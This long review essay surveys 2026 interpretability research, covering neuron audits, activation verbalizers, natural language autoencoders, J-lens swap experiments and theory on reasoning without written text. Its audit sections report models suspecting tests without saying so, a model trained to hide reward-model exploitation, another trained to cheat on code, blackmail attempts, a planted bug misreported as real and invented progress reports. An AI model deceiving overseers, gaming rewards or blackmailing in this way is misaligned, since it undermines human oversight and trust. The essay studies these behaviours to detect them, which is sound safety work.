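Cammarata makes the boldest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. The essay estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of what looked like superposition to neurons gaining related jobs during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" also came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and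 "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before it stops counting, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the figure a rough pointer. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which let a judge model tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

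In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two topics that seem unrelated, John the Ripper (a password-cracking program) and the question of who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it adds the same concept, "John", in both cases.

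This standard is more lenient than it may sound, because the two Johns share only a name. Shone and Dunlap also read the outputs with the J-lens, so their results miss some of what it misses. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons tend to represent related concepts, so a person can often see what each one contributes, but reading one neuron reveals much less than reading the whole step it takes part in.

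*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether this is useful. Neurons picked without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a trained classifier. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a blog post replying to Goodfire, argues that interpretability is meant to catch novel and harmful behaviour, so the choice of test prompts matters. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text might be harder to describe in the situations an auditor cares about.

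If the neuron results hold up, they weaken the premise that nobody knows what happens in the middle layers, because they concern the model's own parts rather than a substitute for them. They came as Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term effort to decompose whole models into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change partly to safety investigations, which often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A description in sentences conveys this more directly than a list of components does.

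### From activations to answers

The early methods for turning an activation into sentences needed no training. Patchscopes runs a model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", inserts an activation from another run, and lets the model finish the sentence. LatentQA instead trains a model to answer questions about activations. Its training data come from conversations where researchers know the right answer, for example because the model was instructed to bring up quantum mechanics. A model trained to describe activations or answer questions about them is called a verbalizer.

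Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such methods needed the activations. They used factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, and gave a control model the original text in place of the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the control and the verbalizer trained with LatentQA both scored 0.64 on average, while Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the control scored higher than both methods. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the prompt.

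Li and colleagues then showed two ways that a verbalizer can get such answers. It can use the input text, much of which a trained network could reconstruct from the activations. A model that answered from the reconstruction did about as well as the LatentQA verbalizer on most of the questions. A verbalizer can also use facts from its own training. When the target model lacked those facts, the verbalizer still used them to make up answers that were worded as readings of the target.

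In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LatentQA-style models on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation, and found consistent improvements on unfamiliar tests. In one example, a model playing the word game Taboo has to hint at a secret word, "tree", without using it, and the oracle names the word from the model's activations. This is a better kind of test because the word is in neither the prompt nor the reply, although an oracle that could reconstruct the hints might guess the word from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this kind of reconstruction as a reason the method remains hard to evaluate.

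Another problem with asking a question is that it suggests an answer. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by around 10%. One oracle, given a query about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes an Anthropic method that starts with two copies of the model to be read. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it, without being asked a question. The other, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages, but not the original prompt, and tries to reproduce the activation.

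Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, which ordinary backpropagation can't pass the error through. It writes several descriptions of an activation $h$, and each description $z$ receives the reward $-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$, where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by regression to turn the descriptions back into activations.

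Exact copies of the model didn't train well, because the verbalizer had never seen an activation in place of a word. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. They trained both copies on these guesses before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of the guesses. Some early runs without this preparation ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

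### What the rebuilding score measures

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

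That figure measures how close two vectors are. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text's meaning to relate to the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that users still rely mainly on the score.

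The two networks do not seem to have developed a private code, which was the most obvious worry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly each time. Deleting true claims about the prompt hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, so this is a poor test of whether any single claim is true.

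More seriously, the score may mostly reward describing the recent text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a version on Qwen3-8B that took in activations from 12 positions. It scored about 0.8, but it tended to copy long runs of words from the prompt. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the prompt, with no description, scored 0.64, so most of the 0.8 could be achieved from the prompt text alone.

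Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. The score kept improving over 500 training steps, but after about the first 100, the descriptions became worse at naming the method the model had used to solve a maths problem silently. They suspect that training replaces details an auditor wants with details that help the reconstruction more.

### What the audits found

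Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. This is good evidence for the reading, because the faulty examples existed independently of the descriptions.

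In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. An attribution graph, which does not use the verbalizer, supported this account.

The best-known finding is that Claude may suspect it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on ordinary conversations.

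Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these rates indirectly, by testing whether they moved in the right direction. The rates rose when the researchers added a vector for being under test, fell when they subtracted it, and fell or stayed level when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have moved in the same way, so the verbalizer adds the interpretation that the model believes it is being tested. The percentages themselves mean little, because sampling more tokens would give each transcript more chances to be flagged. On a blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

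Anthropic also compared auditing tools on a model whose odd behavior had a known cause. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors with the autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time, against less than 3% for those with other tools. Sparse autoencoders yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

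An improvement from 3% to 15% is useful, but the auditor still fails most of the time. Auditors who could search the documents from the model's first stage of training did well without the autoencoder and gained nothing from it. The control is also a problem because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer from a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer had already absorbed the fictitious paper. That makes it hard to rule out the failure Li and colleagues described, where the verbalizer reports its own knowledge.

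### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

These verbalizers sometimes invent things. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes. But they could only check claims about the prompt, which an auditor can read anyway. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

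Their evaluations also can't show whether the verbalizer infers its claims from the prompt. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably have scored well on all of them. In one of the tests Bazzani and Mossing designed to get around this, Qwen3-8B had to judge a blog author's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions seem to reveal information that the model had encoded but couldn't report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model could find the clues there. The guesses used to prepare the verbalizer for training also came from a Claude model, and the verbalizer may have acquired some of that model's skill at spotting such clues.

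Taboo is a cleaner control. Bazzani and Mossing took the activation at the start of the secret-keeping model's reply, before it had given any hints, and made the verbalizer from ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had no information about which word was secret. The descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at this position than anywhere else. The word could not have come from the prompt or the verbalizer itself, so at least some of what these systems write must come from the activation.

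The method is worse at explaining why a model acted as it did. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. They then asked a judge to decide from the descriptions whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor a better design improved the results. The researchers also cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen and others, 2026), which found that several activation-reading methods, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor would need such predictions to identify the cause of an action.

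Researchers have started to reduce the number of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accurate claims during a short final phase of training, and the share of correct claims rose substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the improvement is in claims about the prompt. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single best guess. Two descriptions can produce the same best guess yet fit quite different sets of activations, and only this version gives them different rewards. On three families of open models, it slowed the growth of invented claims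 without making the descriptions less useful.

### Features and sentences on the three tests

Sentences are easier to understand than features because an auditor can read them directly, whereas someone has to work out a feature's label from examples. Sentences can also state relations, such as that even numbers earn a reward, which a list containing "even" and "reward" doesn't specify. The advantage shrinks as training continues because the writing gets worse.

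Features do better than sentences when researchers test a reading by changing the model's activations. The Dallas experiment produced the specific answer that the reading predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". In the written description of the model's activation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the activation. The line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at another layer.

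In another test, the prompt offered Opus a reward for even numbers, but the user had asked for an odd one. When they edited "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, the model chose odd numbers more often. This result is more informative than the rhyme because the edit didn't contain the new answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the edited vector may act like a new instruction. If so, the experiment shows that the model can follow such a vector, but not whether the original description was correct.

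A sparse autoencoder's 65% of variance explained and a verbalizer's score of 0.7 measure coverage differently. The autoencoder explains its share of the variance using features that are linear directions in the activation, while the verbalizer's score includes whatever the reconstructor can infer from a few quoted words. Using neurons as the units of analysis leaves no reconstruction error in the MLPs, because an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, but it omits what attention contributes.

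Each method can also miss information. An autoencoder can lack a feature for an idea that is rare in its training data, which is probably why it missed reward-model bias. A verbalizer might be unable to put some information into words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that the model itself cannot describe. Their Claude verbalizers each read only one layer, and the choice of layer matters. In the auditing contest, verbalizers trained two thirds of the way up the model identified individual biases but never their common cause, which appeared at a layer just before the midpoint.

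The computation the verbalizer needs also limits how much text it can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped with invented facts, which left traces at every token where they appeared, but the signal for the Taboo word was concentrated at one token and weakened as the stretch grew longer. A sparse autoencoder needs far less computation per token and could plausibly run over everything a model writes.

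## Changing the middle layers to test whether the readings matter

A lens can list "spider" even if no later layer uses the concept, so researchers test readings by changing the vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports many such experiments on ordinary Claude models. Most of the experiments change activations along J-lens vectors.

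### Steering, ablation and the swap

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. If $v$ is the direction for "spider", a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Ablation removes the entire component of $h$ along $v$.

The coordinate swap exchanges two concepts. Put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the amounts of the two vectors that together best match $h$, allowing for any overlap between them. With $c = V^\dagger h$ for those two amounts and $\sigma$ for the operation that exchanges them, the new activation is

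$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", then after the swap it contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of $h$ at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

The swap is the most informative of these interventions because it should produce a particular new answer. A failed swap is harder to interpret, as Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). If the J-lens vector points only partly along the direction the model uses, removing it removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention also increases the error. Mistakes in a lens therefore probably harm interventions more than readings.

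### From spider to ant

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, and "soccer" was high in the J-lens readings just before the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby", so what the J-lens read helped determine the answer. But this is an easy test for the J-lens, because its vectors are defined as the ones that make the model say particular words.

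The test is harder to pass when the swapped word is an intermediate step rather than the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider before it can recall how many legs it has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the vectors at every token position changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Neither "ant" nor "6" was in the prompt, so a later step must have used the animal represented in the vector to retrieve the number of legs.

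A similar swap affected a planned rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens list already contained "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Changing the planned last word also changed the word before it, as we would expect if the model were planning ahead. Nanda finds this persuasive despite his group's failed replication.

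Other swaps changed a strategy instead of a word. The model was shown a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat the choice or switch, without writing out any reasoning. The J-lens listed words about repeating in the happy case and words about switching in the sad case, and swapping the two reversed the answer in both cases. Nanda has no good alternative explanation for this result, because the words about repeating appeared at a full stop, where they don't help predict what comes next.

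The arithmetic prompt "(4+17)*2+7=" allows a finer test because it has two hidden intermediate results, 21 and 42. Gurnee and colleagues replaced each in turn with 63. Replacing 42 made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), and replacing 21 made 133 the top answer (63 × 2 + 7). If the swap had only pushed the model toward outputting certain numbers, 63 should have had much the same effect in both places. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7), so the model seems to have represented the multiplication by two as a single operation.

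### Did the swap smuggle in the answer?

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider test with 50 two-hop prompts, which are questions that require using one fact to look up another. They swapped each hidden concept for a random one from the same category, and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that followed from the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

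The vector for "ant" might also contain a little "6", since the two often occur together. The swap would then supply the answer directly, and the experiment wouldn't show that the model had looked anything up. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the hidden concepts or the answers at different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only by carrying the answer along, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median.

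Nanda considers the possibility that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne combines a general direction for Frenchness with a direction for capital cities, and reaches "Paris" without ever identifying France. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the hidden concept (here, France) was much more effective than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. The explanation remains possible for Qwen, where swapping the answer had the larger effect.

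### Which part of the vector matters

A successful swap shows that J-lens vectors can redirect an answer, but other parts of the activation might do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a direction, called a probe, for each hidden concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the probe into a J-space part, made of at most 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

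Gurnee and colleagues swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts. Swapping only the J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for ordinary J-lens swaps. Swapping the remainders did so in 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, that figure fell to 6%. They conclude that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

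This is good evidence that a small, readable part of the vector has an unusually large effect. It's less clear that the remainder does almost nothing by itself. Holding the coordinates fixed blocks the route through the J-space, but it also keeps the original country present in every layer, which counteracts the change to the remainder. The 6% could be partly due to this.

### One concept, many questions

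If the middle layers store "France" in a general form, a single swap there should change the answer to any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in the middle layers as the model processed prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and it answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They then tried countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category and 12 pairs of concepts for each question, for 192 trials in total. The swap succeeded in 76 of them, or 40%. When they subtracted twice as much of the old concept and added twice as much of the new one, it succeeded in 101, or 53%.

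Success rates varied widely around these averages. At ordinary strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never worked. Swaps between months fell in between, and swaps between animals rarely worked. After a failed swap, the model usually gave its original answer, often with the intended one ranked lower among its candidate answers. Swaps failed most often when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active before the swap.

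So the claim that one stored concept serves many purposes has strong support for countries and little for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. One clue is that in the arithmetic prompt, the swaps worked on 21 and 42, which the model had calculated, but had essentially no effect on the 4 and the 17, which it had read. The number words that swaps failed to change were also in the prompts.

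Some failures probably occur because the lens's vocabulary lacks names such as "Tchaikovsky". Using template-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. On a larger set of two-hop prompts, as the hidden concept's name grew longer, J-lens swaps became much less effective but template-lens swaps did not.

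### Tasks that ignore the swap

The swap doesn't affect some tasks even though they depend on the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, and from peseta to franc when asked for the currency used before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. The results were similar across eight passages.

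Line wrapping gave the same result. The researchers swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, and the line breaks didn't move. But the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked how long a line was, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number. Across 11 passages, the model used the line length in all three tasks, but only its answers to the two questions depended on the part that the J-lens reads.

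Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this to the division in people between deliberate thought and routine processing. In their theory of the brain, on which Gurnee and colleagues based their experiments, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can use. On this account, the J-space holds the information needed for flexible tasks, and well-practised tasks bypass it.

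Nobody has an independent way to tell which tasks are flexible. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then it's true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. They acknowledge that they can't predict which computations will use it. This matters for oversight because a harmful behaviour that training had made routine might not show up in the readings.

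The same word can also have different uses at different depths. In one experiment, a sentence implied France without naming it, and the model had to name that country in one task and a different country in the other. Ablating "France" in the late middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it in the early middle layers had almost no effect when the model had to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different country. An auditor who took "France" in the early readings as a sign that the model was about to say it would have been wrong about the word's role.

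### What removing the J-space breaks

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out what the J-space does overall, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, over shorter or longer ranges of layers. They did not ablate the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying what it was about to say.

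With the longest range, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero, while ordinary text prediction changed much less. In tests on 14 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, pick the odd one out and find answers in a passage. But it did worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia.

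Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between shallow tasks and those that need the model to infer something and build on it. A division by type of answer fits almost as well. Performance held up when the model chose from options, gave a verdict or copied from a passage, and fell when it had to produce words that weren't in the prompt. Trivia questions don't fit the first explanation easily, since many need only one recalled fact. The ablation may have made it harder for the model to find the right words as well as to reason, because sparing the most likely next tokens doesn't protect a word the model would have produced a little later.

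### Signs of a test, and two models trained to misbehave

In the audit of the blackmail scenario, the J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised that the situation was staged. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this affected its behaviour by ablating the vectors for 28 such tokens and running six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

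Nanda thinks this experiment is confounded. Ablating the vector for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write the word. Since the model reads its own reasoning as it writes, leaving out a remark about a test could change everything it writes afterwards, regardless of what the middle layers had already represented. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test. The experiment would have been cleaner if the researchers had kept the written reasoning the same in both conditions.

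In an audit of Opus 4.5, a J-lens reading suggested an explanation for the model's behaviour that was not obvious from the transcript. The model searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in the field. The J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the invented results, which suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of that explanation and is very impressed that the lens could suggest it. But nobody altered the reading in this case to confirm that it caused the behaviour.

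Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two models that Anthropic researchers had trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks, first from documents describing it and then through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary programming requests, its readings at the start of the reply contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which were almost absent from a model without this training. The second, like the model in Anthropic's auditing contest, secretly exploited supposed biases in reward models. Even for the question "What is 17 times 23?", its readings included "reward" and "bias", neither of which appeared with the logit lens.

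These results make the J-lens look useful for screening, but they don't show that it detects intentions. The deceptive words in the first model were already common after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. They could reflect a subject that was common in its recent training data, and Nanda suspects that such narrow training often leaves a model thinking about its training topic all the time. He finds the second result much more impressive because many researchers had needed a while to uncover the hidden objective.

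An automated auditor tried the J-lens on less tidy material, judging 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was doing internally in six transcripts. It did about as well with the J-lens as with Natural Language Autoencoders on four transcripts and worse on the other two. In one of those two, it could not confirm that the model had identified a user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Gurnee and colleagues took the correct answers from the autoencoder study, which favours the autoencoders and also means the two methods could share mistakes.

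### Training silent steps through text

If models reason silently with directions for words they might say, changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers ran Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 task prompts, stopped each run partway, and added a request to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection while it could see principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only to produce the reflection. In the evaluations, nobody asked it to reflect.

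The first evaluation used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one and then had to report its progress. The average score, on a scale from 0 (admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The second evaluation used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The J-lens readings in these situations also contained more words such as "ethical" and "truth" than before.

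Ablating 176 vectors for such words raised the trained model's score on the first evaluation from 0.07 back to 0.22, and left the original model at 0.25. The second evaluation was less clear, because ablating 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Nanda regards the training as weak evidence for the theory behind the J-lens, since other theories of how language models work could have led someone to try it. The ablation is better evidence, though the objection to the blackmail test applies here too. Ablating the vector for "honest" may change which words the model writes as well as how it decides.

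The method is relevant to the argument that developers can't train steps they can't read. The researchers trained the model on ordinary sentences, without specifying what any vector should contain, and both its behaviour and the middle-layer readings changed in the direction they wanted.

### From short steps to long reasoning

The success rates of 40% to 70% measure how well researchers can redirect the model, not how reliably it reasons. Unaltered Sonnet 4.5 answers nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. When a swap fails, the model may still have taken the hidden step, but along a direction that the J-lens vector doesn't match closely enough. The rates therefore probably understate how often a hidden concept matters.

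The rates are more discouraging for supervision. If someone tried to correct ten successive hidden steps, and each correction worked 70% of the time independently of the others, all ten would work less than 3% of the time. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, and a supervisor might need to correct only one, but a method that works well for one step could still be of little use for controlling a long chain.

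Nearly all the swaps also involve only one or two hidden steps within a single pass through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the brain can sustain a thought by looping signals through the same circuits, which a transformer can't do within a pass.

Even short silent calculations seem to compete with other silent tasks for room. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out $3^2 - 2$. At positions where one of the two silent tasks appeared among the top ten J-lens tokens, the other also appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% when each task had its own prompt. The calculation's answer reached the top five somewhere in the reply in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only silent task. When Claude thought about two unrelated concepts and did no calculation, the concepts shared positions about as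 often as chance would predict.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ablating the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps store what the model would otherwise have to hold in its vectors. Ordinary models haven't been trained to pass those vectors on to their next step, so these experiments can't show whether doing so would work as well as writing.

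## What theory says about computing without text

The interventions on Claude reached only one or two hidden steps within a single pass through the layers. Mathematical results about transformers cover much longer computations, including some by models that nobody has built.

### How much a vector can hold

In a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers, a token carries at most 17.6 bits and a vector can hold 131,072, about 7,400 times as much. The gap is narrower in small models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) lists a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and vectors of 1,152 numbers for Gemma 3 1B. A token in that model carries at most 18 bits, and a vector at 16 bits per number can hold 18,432, or 1,024 times as much.

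Both figures are upper limits. A token carries its maximum only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, but most words in a sentence are fairly predictable. The vector's limit is probably much further above what a model can use. To use all 131,072 bits, later layers would have to respond differently to every setting of every number, down to the last binary digit. But a layer adds up thousands of products at a time, so changing the last digit of one number has almost no effect. Superposition also requires most concepts to be inactive at any moment.

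The J-space allows a rough estimate of the difference. Gurnee and colleagues matched a typical middle-layer activation with about 25 J-lens directions. Specifying which 25, out of a vocabulary of 200,000, takes about 360 bits, or roughly 20 tokens' worth. The activation's content is larger, since each direction also has a strength and the J-space covers at most a tenth of the variance, but nothing suggests that it comes close to 131,072 bits.

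The text so far determines every vector in an ordinary transformer, so this capacity adds no information that the transcript lacks. The number of consecutive steps is more tightly limited, because the model can only feed results from its last layers back to its first by writing text.

### Which tasks need many steps in a row

Suppose three cups stand in a row and someone swaps pairs of them 1,024 times. Any two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so a model can work out 512 rearrangements at once instead of following the swaps one by one. It can then keep combining the results in pairs until, after ten rounds in all, one rearrangement is left. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that a single transformer layer can do this if it runs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times for $n$ operations, provided the operations form a finite group (roughly,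 a fixed set of moves that can be combined and undone). For the cups, their formula requires vectors of only 42 numbers.

The number of steps a person would write down can therefore be much larger than the depth a task requires. Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve in a reasonable number of steps can't be solved by a shallow parallel computation. One is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is a shallow parallel computation, so if the conjectures are right, it must fail on large enough versions of these problems when it has to answer immediately.

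A chain of thought lifts this limit. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier theoretical work showing that transformers of constant depth can solve some of these inherently serial problems if they write out intermediate steps. These results concern inputs that grow without bound, so a developer can't use them to work out how long a problem has to be before a particular model with 94 layers needs to write.

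### Replacing written steps with loops

Looping is another way to get more depth. Take a model with 4 opening layers, a block of 8 layers that runs $r$ times, and 4 closing layers. Its depth is

$$4 + 8r + 4 = 8 + 8r.$$

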